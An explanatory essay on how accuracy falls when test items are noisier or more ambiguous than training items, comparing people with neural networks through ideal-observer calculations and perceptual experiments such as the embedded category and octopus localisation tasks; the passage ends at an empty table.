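# How accuracy falls when test problems are more uncertain than training problems, in people and in machines

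## What it means for a test to be more uncertain than the training

People and computer programs often learn a task from clear examples and then have to perform it on unclear ones, and their accuracy usually falls. For example, a medical student practises on textbook scans and later reads blurred ones, and a speech recogniser learns from studio recordings and then runs in a moving car. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers want to know how much of that fall would occur with any solver, and what they can infer from the rest about what the learner took from training.

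Suppose a person and an artificial neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units) both learn to tell wolves from huskies in photographs taken on clear days, and each reaches 95% accuracy. On photographs from foggy days, the person's accuracy falls to 80% and the network's to 65%. These invented numbers alone don't show how well either one handles the added uncertainty. Fog hides ears and muzzles, so even a perfect solver would lose some accuracy. The person has also seen fog before, though nobody knows how often, while the network's training included no fog.

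The move from clear air to fog is an uncertainty shift, a change between training and test that makes the evidence in each test item weaker, noisier or more ambiguous. Machine-learning researchers class tests with such a shift as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, a wider category that covers any test on data unlike the training data. Many OOD tests involve no uncertainty shift. A sharp photograph of a wolf on a beach may be unlike anything in the training set, but the evidence that the animal is a wolf is still strong.

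### Noise, ambiguity and difficulty

Noise is random variation that hides the information in an item, like the grain in a night photograph or the hiss on a phone line. Fog obscures a photograph partly by lowering the contrast until the camera's grain hides the remaining detail.

An item is ambiguous when its evidence fits more than one answer. Noise can cause ambiguity, but clear items can be ambiguous too. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) cite a classic finding by the linguist William Labov that people may call the same cup a bowl when the context is soup and a vase when the context is flowers. The cup is in plain view, but its shape falls between categories. A slightly grainy picture of a giraffe, by contrast, is noisy but not ambiguous.

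Difficulty is how often solvers fail an item, for any reason. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one's head is very difficult, even though the evidence is complete and fits exactly one answer. Ambiguous items tend to be difficult, but difficulty alone doesn't show that an item is ambiguous. If a test gets harder because its problems take more steps, there has been no uncertainty shift, and accuracy may have fallen because of limited memory or patience.

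Let *x* be the evidence in an item, *y* the answer, and *p(y|x)* the probability of each answer given that evidence. An item is ambiguous when *p(y|x)* is spread over several answers. If a grey shape in the fog is a wolf with probability 0.7 and a husky with probability 0.3, the best policy is to answer "wolf", which is wrong three times in ten.

### Uncertain evidence and too little learning

A solver who knows those two probabilities exactly still cannot tell which animal it is. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the confidence of classifiers, defines it as the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of *p(y|x)* would face. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip, which no amount of training data lets a language model predict correctly more than half the time. Epistemic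 uncertainty is the learner's ignorance of *p(y|x)*. Someone who has seen only four wolves may hesitate over a sharp photograph, and seeing more wolves should resolve the doubt.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which features are measured and which model is used. If the person in the fog gets a heat camera, *x* now includes an outline that the fog had hidden. Some of the overlap between wolf and husky disappears, although nobody has learned anything new about wolves. *JUCAL* notes more generally that measuring extra features can lower "irreducible" uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a model tracking more hidden factors can find structure in what a simpler model treats as noise.

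Researchers disagree about which uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or irreducible. The paper *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that includes everything the best model of a chosen class would still be unsure of, even if some of that uncertainty exists only because the class is too simple. Opponents reply that a better class of model would remove that part, so it was never irreducible. Their usage seems safer for comparing people with machines. If a network is too simple to recognise wolves in fog, attributing its errors to the fog would hide the limitation that the experiment is meant to detect. The benchmark has to be the highest accuracy that any solver could reach from the same picture.

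More training also does not always remove ignorance. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's much-cited 2017 definition of epistemic uncertainty is what "can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the right answer depends on a hidden quantity *J* with two equally likely values, and the learner's data carry no information about *J*. More observations of the same sort leave the uncertainty at log 2 (one bit), however many there are, but a single observation from a place the learner never sampled reveals *J*. The paper therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

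An uncertainty shift can make a network fail even when it has plenty of training data. A million sunny photographs may contain nothing about how fog alters the outline of a wolf, and photographs from one foggy afternoon may be enough to teach it.

### The basic experiment

Experimenters pick a scale of uncertainty, such as the thickness of fog or the width of a blur, and train the learner at one level or a few. Then they stop the learning and test at other levels, as well as at the training level for comparison. To stop a network from learning, they freeze its connection strengths. With people, they withhold feedback about which answers were right, though participants may still get used to the look of fog. The result is a curve of accuracy against level of uncertainty.

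In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) took five well-known image-recognition networks trained on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and left them unchanged. Lohn then tested them on a thousand ImageNet photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, random specks, darkening and blacked-out squares, at ten strengths each. The pattern of decline in accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. Under one common kind of blur, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line and then levelled off far above guessing. Many small black patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same share of the picture. Two of the networks held up comparatively well when the pictures became darker or brighter, and a different two did so when noise was added.

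The steepness of such curves depends on the scale the experimenter chooses. Lohn tested two kinds of specks over a milder range than the other degradations, because specks affected the networks more than they affect people. A drop that looks sudden on that scale would look even more sudden on the wider one. Lohn also tested no people and did not calculate the highest accuracy possible, so the curves show how far accuracy fell but not how much of the drop was unavoidable.

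In an interpolation test, the level of uncertainty falls between levels from training, as when learners practise in clear air and thick fog and are then tested in mist. In an extrapolation test, the level lies beyond the training range, as in fog thicker than any they practised in. Extrapolation is usually harder. A learner with one habit for clear air and another for thick fog can get by in mist by using the habit for whichever it more resembles, but thicker fog has a familiar case on only one side.

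A further variant adds a control group that trains at the test's level of uncertainty. Suppose learners who trained in clear air score 65 per cent in fog, and similar learners who trained in fog score 77. The 12-point difference is an estimate of the transfer gap, the accuracy lost by training at a different level of uncertainty from the test. Without the control group, an experimenter sees only the fall from 95 to 65 and cannot tell how much of it better-matched training would have prevented. The comparison assumes that learners gain as much from practice in fog as from practice in clear air, which may not be true.

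### Graceful and brittle degradation

Degradation is graceful when accuracy falls about as far as the ceiling, which is the accuracy of the best possible solver. It is brittle when accuracy falls much further, or much more suddenly, than the loss of information explains. The steepness of the fall is therefore not enough to tell the two apart. For example, a drop from 95 to 60 per cent is graceful if the ceiling drops to 62, while a drop from 95 to 80 is a bad sign if the added uncertainty hides nothing that matters and the ceiling has not moved. Everyday usage is looser, and the two words were not originally opposites, since they came from different fields and described different problems.

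The term "graceful degradation" comes from engineers who worried about broken parts. In *A Multiprocessing Structure*, Alonso, Hopkins and Thaler (1967) were planning computers for spacecraft after Apollo. These computers would have to run for years with perhaps millions of electronic elements, some of which were sure to fail. The older remedy was redundancy, in which spare elements keep a circuit working perfectly until too many have failed, and then the whole system fails. Alonso and colleagues described a "new concept", in which the failure of a circuit reduces the machine's output without stopping it. In their design, several small processors share one data line and none is the master. Any free processor takes the next job requested on the line, so losing one processor slows the computer but doesn't stop it. They remarked that the brain has this property, and added that automata built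 from artificial neurons did not yet look promising for the purpose.

Engineers later treated degradation and failure as separate conditions. Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, illustrates the difference with a leaking car brake, which is degraded when the driver has to press harder than usual and has failed when the car does not stop in time.

In the 1970s vision researchers extended the phrase "graceful degradation" from damaged machines to damaged data, adopting the design principle that a rough input should still yield a rough answer. In the 1980s builders of neural-network models of memory found that their models had this property without being designed for it. In one kind of model, each remembered person is a unit with links to that person's age, job and other details, and a question switches on some of those details. If one detail in the question is wrong, the right person's unit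 responds less strongly, but usually still more strongly than the others. If errors make the question fit someone else better, the model retrieves that person instead.

Brittleness began as a complaint about expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers intended and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond them. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and, within its field, scored about as well as specialists. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. Lenat,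 Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, attributed brittleness to problems the builders had not foreseen. They argued that people facing unforeseen problems use more general knowledge, and they set out to build a very large store of it for machines.

The original charge of brittleness concerned scope, not noisy evidence. MYCIN had its own measures of uncertainty for diagnoses, and the fact about the cholera bacteria was clear, but MYCIN had no concept of a patient who could die. The charge therefore does not extend to foggy photographs without further argument.

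The charge of brittleness carried over to neural networks, even though cognitive scientists had proposed them partly to escape that weakness in symbolic programs, as Ilievski and colleagues recount. By 2020 the complaint was common enough for Lohn to write against it. Lohn took brittleness to mean that a system works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and doubted both claims. The best image classifiers of the time still erred on more than one picture in a hundred. A classifier processing ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the least demanding failure rate in aviation standards. Outside the bounds, accuracy mostly fell gradually, whereas a brittle system's accuracy would drop suddenly.

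Lohn's other example was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the mid-2010s, whose developers had also tested human transcribers. On one set of clean recordings, the machine got 5.2 per cent of words wrong and the people 5.8 per cent. On recordings made in real noisy places, the machine got 21.6 per cent wrong and the people 11.8 per cent. The machine's error rate roughly quadrupled while the human rate doubled, so Lohn was generous to call the two falls in accuracy comparable in magnitude. The machine may also have trained on similar noise, in which case the noisy recordings were hardly a shift for it.

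### Two meanings of "generalisation"

Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers both describe success on a test more uncertain than the training as generalisation, but they use the word differently. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three senses: the process of forming something general from examples, the product of that process (a concept, a rule or a fitted model), and the application of the product to new cases. Cognitive scientists mostly mean abstraction, the forming of a concept that a person can apply in a new setting. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean accurate predictions on new data. Their classical theory assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and it offers no general guarantees for data from a different one.

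The foggy test measures how well people and networks apply what they learned in training. A person may understand the concept of a wolf well enough to explain it and still guess badly at grey shapes, while a network may sort the shapes well using a statistical regularity that nobody would call a concept. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether either one has the concept.

Ilievski and colleagues write that people generalise robustly under noise and shifts, while statistical systems can be expected to generalise only within the range of their training data. They make this claim in a broad overview, without giving a noise level or a ceiling. Lohn's networks fit the claim about statistical systems poorly, because they had trained only on clean pictures and still did much better than guessing under heavy blur.

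## How far accuracy must fall in theory

Nobody can calculate the exact ceiling on accuracy for Lohn's photographs, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible picture of every object. But when an experimenter sets the rule that generates the items, researchers can calculate the ceiling using probability theory. They do this with an ideal observer, an imaginary solver that knows the rule and makes the best possible use of the evidence in each item, so it errs only when the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

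### Overlap between categories

The ideal observer starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each answer before seeing the item. For instance, it might treat wolves and huskies as equally common. It then calculates the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the animal were a wolf or if it were a husky. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each answer and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is *p(y|x)*, and the ideal observer gives the answer with the highest value.

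Its chance of being right on an item equals that highest value, which is 0.7 for the grey shape in the fog. If half of a test is such shapes and the other half is animals it can identify with certainty, its accuracy is 85 per cent. The accuracy ceiling is always the average of these chances over all the items in the test.

*Classification at the accuracy limit* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) derives the maximum possible accuracy from the overlap between categories. In its worked example, 30 per cent of the data points come from one class and 70 per cent from another, and the two classes' ranges of values partly overlap. A classifier that has learned both distributions perfectly still gets only 85.9 per cent right, while one that has learned them roughly gets 78.5 per cent. The formula for the limit assumes that each data point is assigned to the class under which it is most probable,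 regardless of how common each class is. A classifier that also used the class proportions might therefore do slightly better when the classes are unequal in size.

The same team generated artificial data with two measured features and moved the centres of two classes gradually apart. A small neural network and several statistical classifiers, built on quite different principles, followed the calculated ceiling, except for one classifier that treats the features as unrelated, which fell short when the classes lay close together. Metzner and colleagues then turned to recordings of brain activity during sleep, which specialists sort into five stages. They had no formula for the ceiling here, but accuracy never rose above 70 per cent, however much training data they used, and two very different classifiers ended up equally accurate. They concluded that both had reached the limit. This inference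 is weaker than the result for artificial data, because both classifiers used features that the researchers had already extracted from the recordings, and they may have been equally accurate because the extraction had discarded useful information.

Adding noise to a test can't raise the highest accuracy possible on it. A solver with clear photographs could add the grain itself and then answer exactly as the best solver of grainy photographs would, so clear photographs must allow at least the same accuracy. Noise that hides only details irrelevant to the answer doesn't lower the limit either. Metzner and colleagues found that some transformations left the accuracy limit unchanged even though they destroyed much of the information in the data.

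### Three sources of a fall

An experimenter who knows the ceiling can divide a fall in accuracy into three parts. In the invented foggy test, the learners scored 95 per cent in clear air and 65 in fog, and the control group that trained in fog scored 77. Suppose the ceiling is 98 per cent in clear air and 85 in fog.

The ceiling drops by 13 points, which no training could have prevented. The transfer gap accounts for another 12. The remaining 5 points come from the learners' ordinary imperfections, which make them fall further short of the ceiling in fog. With matched training, they miss it by 3 points in clear air, and the control group misses it by 8 in fog. Inattention, too little practice or a network too simple for the task could all cause such a shortfall.

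In symbols, let *C* be the ceiling, *M* the accuracy of learners who trained at the level of the test, and *T* the accuracy of learners who trained at the clear level. With 0 for the clear level and 1 for the uncertain one, the fall is

*M*₀ − *T*₁ = (*C*₀ − *C*₁) + (*M*₁ − *T*₁) + [(*C*₁ − *M*₁) − (*C*₀ − *M*₀)]

The last bracket is zero if learners fall equally far below the ceiling in fog and in clear air, and negative if they come closer to it in fog. A learner who always scores 10 points below the ceiling is a poor solver, but that gap doesn't add to the fall in accuracy because it is the same in both conditions.

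Human accuracy is a poor substitute for *C*. Deep networks that recognise objects rely on a band of spatial frequencies (which range from coarse shapes to fine detail) two to four times as wide as the band people rely on. This could be a defect in the networks, or they could be using information that people miss. Comparing the networks with people can't settle which, so *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, a conference abstract from York University, uses ideal observers instead.

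### A narrow category inside a wide one

Vision researchers have a task for which all of this can be worked out on paper. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) used it with striped patches and ellipses. A computer picks one of two categories with equal probability, draws a tilt from it and shows a figure with that tilt. The solver has to name the category. Both categories centre on horizontal (0°), but the standard deviation of the tilts is 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the wide one. About two-thirds of narrow-category tilts therefore lie within 3° of horizontal. Researchers call this the embedded category task because the narrow category sits inside the wide one. Adler and Ma compare it to judging whether two line segments belong together, since segments of one edge line up closely, while unrelated segments can lie at any angle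 and sometimes line up by chance.

The solver gets only a reading *x*, which is the tilt plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. The error doesn't depend on the tilt, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Readings from the narrow category have variance *v*₁ = 9 + *s*², and readings from the wide category have variance *v*₂ = 144 + *s*².

If all the quantities follow bell curves, the curve for variance *v* has height e^(−*x*²/2*v*)/√(2π*v*) at *x*. The ideal observer answers "narrow" when the narrow curve is the higher of the two at its reading. The logarithm of the ratio of the two heights is

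½ ln(*v*₂/*v*₁) − (*x*²/2)(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

The first term favours "narrow", whose curve is taller in the middle, and the second favours "wide" more and more as the reading moves away from horizontal. They balance at a distance *k* from horizontal, where

*k*² = ln(*v*₂/*v*₁) · *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

The best rule is to answer "narrow" when the reading is within *k* of horizontal, and "wide" otherwise. Its accuracy is ½ + Φ(*k*/√*v*₁) − Φ(*k*/√*v*₂), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

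Even with no noise, the ceiling on accuracy is 79.1 per cent, because the categories overlap near horizontal. The table gives the best boundary and the ceiling at three levels of noise. Its last column gives the accuracy of a learner who found the best boundary at *s* = 1° and kept using it.

| Noise *s* | Best boundary *k* | Ceiling | Accuracy with the boundary kept at 5.4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 5.4° | 78.3% | 78.3% |
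| 5° | 8.3° | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| 10° | 12.6° | 59.6% | 56.2% |

The boundary moves outward because noise scatters the narrow category's readings. With little noise, a reading of 8° comes from the wide category with probability 0.84. At *s* = 10°, readings from the narrow category have a standard deviation of more than 10°, and a reading of 8° comes from the narrow category with probability 0.56.

From *s* = 1° to *s* = 10°, the learner with the unmoved boundary loses 22.1 points of accuracy. The drop in the ceiling accounts for 18.7 of them and the transfer gap for 3.4. The third part is zero because this imaginary learner reached the ceiling at the level it trained on. At *s* = 10°, the ceiling is only 9.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the transfer gap removes more than a third of the possible gain over guessing.

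Accuracy is also a rather insensitive measure here. At the highest noise level, it would take more than 800 trials for a shortfall of 3.4 points to be twice its standard error. The answers differ far more: at *s* = 10°, the ideal observer says "narrow" on 68 per cent of trials and the learner with the old boundary on only 33 per cent, a difference that would show up within a few dozen trials. The learner is better than the ideal observer at recognising wide items (73 per cent against 42) but much worse at recognising narrow ones (39 against 77), and these differences nearly cancel in the average.

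The transfer gap can be larger when the test is clearer than the training. A learner who finds the best boundary at *s* = 10° and keeps it at *s* = 1° improves from 59.6 to 64.8 per cent, but 78.3 per cent is possible. The transfer gap is therefore 13.5 points, four times as large as in the other direction.

A solver that knows the right rule will still score below the ceiling if it misjudges the noise. Suppose it applies the formula for *k* correctly but believes that *s* is 5° when it is 10°. It then sets the boundary at 8.3° and scores 58.4 per cent, 1.2 points below the ceiling. Researchers call this model mismatch. Adler and Ma allowed for it when they fitted models to people's answers, by letting a person's belief about the noise differ from the actual noise.

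### Whose noise counts

The calculation treats *s* as a property of the evidence, but in Adler and Ma's experiment each figure had an exact tilt. The researchers made the tilt harder to see by fading the stripes or making the ellipses rounder, so the error came largely from the viewer. A program that read the tilt from the display settings could have been at most 79.1 per cent accurate, however hard the tilt was to see.

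There are therefore two ceilings on accuracy, one for the best possible solver given the whole picture and one for the best possible solver given only what a particular person's eyes take in. Psychologists mostly use the second, because they want to know what people do with the information that reaches them. The second is too lenient to the person when comparing them with a network on the same pictures, because it leaves out errors caused by information the eyes lose. A fall in accuracy that looks unavoidable under the second ceiling may be partly avoidable under the first.

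To calculate the second ceiling, researchers have to estimate *s* from behaviour. Adler and Ma's participants also did a task with two side-by-side categories, one centred 4° to the left of horizontal and the other 4° to the right, both with a standard deviation of 5°. The ideal observer's accuracy on this task is Φ(4/√(25 + *s*²)). Someone who answers as well as possible and gets 64 per cent right must have an *s* of about 10°, and their ceiling on the embedded task would be 59.6 per cent. In one analysis, Adler and Ma also applied noise estimates from the side-by-side task to the embedded task, but they fitted them to all the answers rather than to a single percentage. Estimating *s* from accuracy assumes that all errors come from noise and the overlap between categories. If some are slips of the finger, the estimate of *s* will be too high and the ceiling too low.

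### Weighing evidence against a prior

In many tasks the solver must estimate a quantity rather than choose a category. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asked people to find an octopus hidden along the width of a screen. They saw eight dots, described as its tentacles, scattered around its true position. Each octopus also had a favourite area, which participants could learn because the true position appeared after every guess. Participants could therefore use both the dots on the current trial and a prior built up from earlier trials.

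Let the prior be a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *P*, and let the evidence be a reading *x* with error variance *E*. The probability of each possible position *θ*, given both, is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

e^(−(*θ* − *m*)²/2*P*) · e^(−(*x* − *θ*)²/2*E*)

The best estimate is the *θ* at which this product peaks. There the slope of the exponent is zero, so (*θ* − *m*)/*P* = (*x* − *θ*)/*E*, and solving for *θ* gives

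*θ* = *w* · *x* + (1 − *w*) · *m*, where *w* = *P*/(*P* + *E*)

The weight *w* on the evidence is near 1 when the evidence is precise and near 0 when it is much noisier than the prior. In *Bayesian models of perception and action*, Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022) write the same estimate in terms of precision (one divided by the variance), weighting each source in proportion to its precision.

For the octopus with the larger favourite area, the prior's standard deviation was 2.5 per cent of the screen's width, so *P* is 6.25. The dots had a standard deviation of 0.6, 3 or 6 per cent. Averaging eight dots divides their variance by eight, which makes *E* 0.045, 1.125 or 4.5. The ideal weights on the dots are 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58. The ideal observer almost ignores the favourite area when the dots are tightly clustered. When they are widely scattered, its estimate lies a little more than halfway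 from the centre of that area to the middle of the dots.

Estimation tasks have no percentage correct, but the typical error follows much the same pattern as accuracy. The ideal observer's typical error grows from 0.98 per cent of the screen's width at the medium scatter to 1.62 per cent at the high scatter. A learner who keeps the medium weight of 0.85 at the high scatter has a typical error of 1.84 per cent. Again, the added noise causes most of the increase in error, and the outdated weight causes a smaller part.

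### Computing an answer and looking one up

A solver can arrive at the right weights in more than one way. One kind of learner tracks how variable the prior and the evidence are and computes *w* on each trial. Another keeps a look-up table with an entry for each training condition. For example, it goes to the middle of the dots when they are tight and stops 15 per cent short when they are medium. It learns these entries by trial and error from feedback, without needing to track variance. After enough practice on those conditions, the two learners give identical responses.

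For this reason, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether someone reasons by Bayes' rule. They described a process that combines visual cues almost perfectly but hardly resembles Bayesian calculation, and they proposed transfer as a stronger test. A Bayesian solver should be able to immediately and correctly combine a prior it has learned with evidence of a reliability it has never met alongside that prior. This ability is called Bayesian transfer. On the first trial with widely scattered dots, the learner that computes gives them a weight of 0.58. The other learner needs feedback before its responses improve, because its look-up table has no entry for such dots.

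With feedback, both learners will eventually reach 0.58, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to stop the feedback or look at the earliest trials. The learner that computes also needs to know how noisy the new evidence is. It can see the scatter of the dots directly, but with a faint striped patch it has to sense its own uncertainty, and a failure to transfer might mean only that it can't do this.

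The harder problem is that a learner can do more with a table than read off the nearest entry. Suppose it has stored weights of 0.99 for a scatter of 0.6 per cent and 0.85 for a scatter of 3 per cent, and draws a straight line through them. At a scatter of 6 per cent, the line gives a weight of 0.67. This is too high, but the weight has fallen, as it should, immediately and without feedback. An experimenter who tested only whether people rely less on the new, noisier evidence would count this learner as Bayesian.

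On the embedded category task, such a shortcut lowers accuracy by almost nothing. A learner that knows the best boundaries at *s* = 1° and *s* = 5° and extends the line through them puts the boundary at 11.9° for *s* = 10°, where the best boundary is 12.6°. Its accuracy there is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible, because accuracy hardly changes near the ideal boundary. Adler and Ma included rules of this sort among the models they compared, with boundaries that move in proportion to *s* or to *s*², after noticing that the ideal boundaries move roughly this way over parts of their range. To distinguish those rules from Bayes' rule, they had to fit each model to people's individual responses at each tilt.

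Nearly perfect accuracy at a new noise level is thus good evidence that a solver adjusts for uncertainty, in tasks where adjusting matters. It is much weaker evidence that the solver computes probabilities. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether performance will hold up under noise, within the range where the shortcut works. Beyond that range, a straight line through the octopus weights would eventually go below zero, and the learner would start to move away from the dots.

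### When no adjustment is needed

In the task with two equally wide categories side by side, the best boundary is halfway between them at every level of noise, because noise spreads both sets of readings by the same amount and the curves still cross at 0°. The ceiling still falls, from 78.4 per cent at *s* = 1° to 71.4 at 5° and 64.0 at 10°, but the accuracy of a learner that stored "answer 'right' if the reading is to the right of horizontal" falls exactly with it, so the transfer gap is zero. A learner that computes its answers and one that looks them up give the same answer on every trial, so even accuracy that matches the ceiling at every noise level cannot show whether a learner can take uncertainty into account.

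Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, say that a test of whether people move their boundaries must reward them for doing so, and that the experimenter must know which quantity the boundary applies to. In a 2011 experiment, Rahnev and colleagues asked people to detect faint striped patches, some where they were attending and some elsewhere. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that people could tell patch from no patch equally well in both places, and found that people were more inclined to report a patch in the unattended place. They explained this by proposing that people use a single boundary and don't move it when they are attending less and are therefore less certain.

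Lee and colleagues showed that the data fit many other explanations. An experiment of this kind yields two measurements, how well people distinguish patch from no patch and how readily they say yes. But the explanation has three unknowns: the strength of the inner signal, its noise and the position of the boundary. If inattention doubles the noise, the findings fit any boundary less than twice as high as the attended one, including one that does not move and one that rises by 41 per cent, in proportion to the square root of the noise. The embedded category task avoids both problems because the tilts are known in degrees and the best boundary moves.

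Even a task with side-by-side categories can distinguish the two learners if the experimenter asks for confidence as well as a choice. The ideal observer's boundary stays at 0° as *s* increases, but its confidence falls. For a reading of 5° to the right, the probability that "right" is correct is 0.82 at *s* = 1° and 0.58 at *s* = 10°. A learner whose stored confidence depends only on the reading would still be 82 per cent sure at *s* = 10°.

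Another way is to make one category more common. Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*. They used the same pair of equally wide categories, but around vertical instead of horizontal, and in some blocks of trials one category came up three times as often as the other. The noisier the reading, the more this prior should count. The best boundary lies (25 + *s*²)/8 · ln 3 degrees into the rarer category's side, which is 3.6° at *s* = 1° and 17.2° at *s* = 10°. At *s* = 10°, the ideal observer names the common category almost every time and gets 75.8 per cent right. A learner that keeps the boundary at 3.6° gets 69.2 per cent, which is worse than the 75 per cent it would get by ignoring the picture and always naming the common category.

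## Experiments that give trained people a new level of noise

Kiryakova and colleagues wanted to know whether people in the octopus task compute the weight they give the dots or recall it from memory. They trained participants on two levels of scatter and added a third level, with wider scatter, partway through the experiment.

### The octopus experiments

There were two octopuses, a white one on the left of the screen and a black one on the right. One stayed close to its favourite spot, with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of the screen's width (the paper gives both 1 and 1.3). The other roamed more widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent. Participants therefore had to learn two priors, and the colour of the eight dots showed which one applied.

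Twenty-six people each moved a net to where they thought an octopus was, 1,500 times in about an hour and a half. After each guess, a red dot marked the true position, and they earned a point if the net had caught the octopus. In the first three of the five blocks, the dots they guessed from had low or medium scatter. High scatter first appeared in the fourth block, mixed in with the other two levels, and from then on each octopus appeared with it 50 times per block. Participants sometimes had to guess without any dots, so the researchers could check what they had learned about where each octopus tended to be.

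Kiryakova and colleagues measured how much weight people gave the dots by fitting a straight line to each person's guesses, plotted against the middle of the dots. The slope is 1 for someone who always guesses the middle of the dots and 0 for someone who ignores them. When the scatter increases from medium to high, the ideal weight falls by about 0.3 for either octopus.

People had learned the octopuses' habits well. Without dots, their guesses had a typical standard deviation of 1.4 per cent of the screen's width for one octopus and 2.5 per cent for the other, almost the same as the octopuses' own. They also adjusted in the right direction, relying less on the dots when the scatter was medium and when the octopus was the more predictable one. But at medium scatter they still relied on the dots far more than the ideal observer would, and at high scatter their reliance fell only slightly further,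 by an amount that would turn up by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

These participants seemed neither to compute the weight nor to look it up. At high scatter, the weight didn't drop immediately, as it would have if they had computed it, and it didn't fall reliably between the fourth and fifth blocks, as it would have if they had been learning a look-up table from feedback. The evidence against the look-up table is fairly weak, though. The weight at medium scatter fell slowly over all five blocks, so participants might have needed more than the 100 trials per octopus they had at high scatter.

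In a second experiment, 12 new participants did the same task but were also given a hint that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other moves "quite a bit". They were told nothing more about the dots, yet they gave the dots reliably less weight at high scatter than at medium (p = 0.034), and a direct comparison confirmed that this drop was larger than in the first experiment. Kiryakova and colleagues suggest that the hint freed some memory and attention for the rest of the task. The weights at medium and high scatter were still well above the ideal.

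This looks like Bayesian transfer, but some of the drop could come from quick learning at the new level, because the red dot kept appearing after every guess in the last two blocks and the analysis averaged over whole blocks. Kiryakova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

### A group that trained at the new level

The third experiment tested whether people had weighted the dots badly because the high scatter arrived late. It gave another 12 people all three levels of scatter from the first block, without the hint. The late arrival was apparently not the cause, because this group also relied too heavily on the dots. By the fourth block, its weights were very similar to those of the people who first saw the high scatter in that block.

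The third group can serve as the control group that trains at the test's level of uncertainty. It did no better in this respect, so the transfer gap was probably small and most of the shortfall from the ideal would have occurred with matched training too. The comparison is rough because the group was small and had not learned the more predictable octopus's habits as well as the other groups had, with its guesses for that octopus varying by 2.2 per cent without dots.

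Kiryakova and colleagues then looked for the source of the overreliance. They measured people's errors in a separate task that only required finding the middle of the dots, and used these errors to compare three accounts of how people decide how much to rely on the dots. People might go by the scatter of the dots, by their own error in judging where the middle is, or by both. The second account fitted best. People behaved as if they could go wrong only in finding the middle, and neglected the chance that the octopus was some way from it. However, people relied on the dots even more than this account predicted, and a general tendency to underestimate noise would produce much the same results.

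The researchers rejected another possible explanation, that people lost so little by weighting the dots badly that they had no reason to take more care. They rejected it because the participants caught fewer octopuses than the ideal observer would have, particularly when the octopus was the predictable one.

The habit also doesn't seem to come from confusion on the first day. Goodwin, Hester and Garrido (2023), in *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, tested 35 people twice on a similar task. The average weight on the visual cue was 0.63 the first time and 0.65 the second, and both times it differed from the ideal in three of the four conditions.

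### A score for transfer

If people always misjudge noise, they will fall short of the ideal observer at a new level of noise even when they perfectly transfer what they learned, so comparing them with the ideal observer is a poor test of transfer. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, therefore compared each person with a prediction based on that person's own behaviour in training.

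Their participants, tested online, had to find a coin that somebody had thrown into a pond. Five dots showed the splashes. The coin usually landed near the middle of the screen, and how near depended on the thrower's accuracy. People could learn this accuracy because they saw the coin's true position after each guess. In the transfer phase, the only feedback was their score, shown either after every hit or, in a later version, as a total every 15 trials. Performance on the new combinations was no better in the last ten trials than in the first ten, so people don't seem to have learned much from the score.

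The transfer score divides the change that a person made by the change that the person should have made:

transfer score = (measured weight − learned weight) / (predicted weight − learned weight)

To find the predicted weight, the researchers began with a task in which people only had to find the middle of the splashes. The variance of a person's errors there, *E*, stands for the noise in that person's evidence. In training, the person then gave the splashes some weight *w*. Turning the weight formula around gives the variance of the prior that would make this weight correct:

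*P* = *E* · *w*/(1 − *w*)

The researchers put this *P* and the person's *E* for the new splashes into the weight formula to predict the new weight. Suppose *E* is 1 in some unit and the person's weight in training is 0.8, which makes *P* equal to 4. If *E* is 4 for the new splashes, the predicted weight is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the person lowers the weight only to 0.65, they have made half of the predicted change, and the transfer score is 0.5. A score of 1 means ideal transfer, and a score of 0 or less means none. Someone who trusts the splashes too much throughout can still score 1.

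Lin and colleagues ran each of their two experiments on a discovery sample and then again on a larger validation sample. The table gives the median transfer score in each group, except for the first two entries in the discovery column, which are means.

| What was new in the transfer phase | Discovery | Validation |
|---|---|---|
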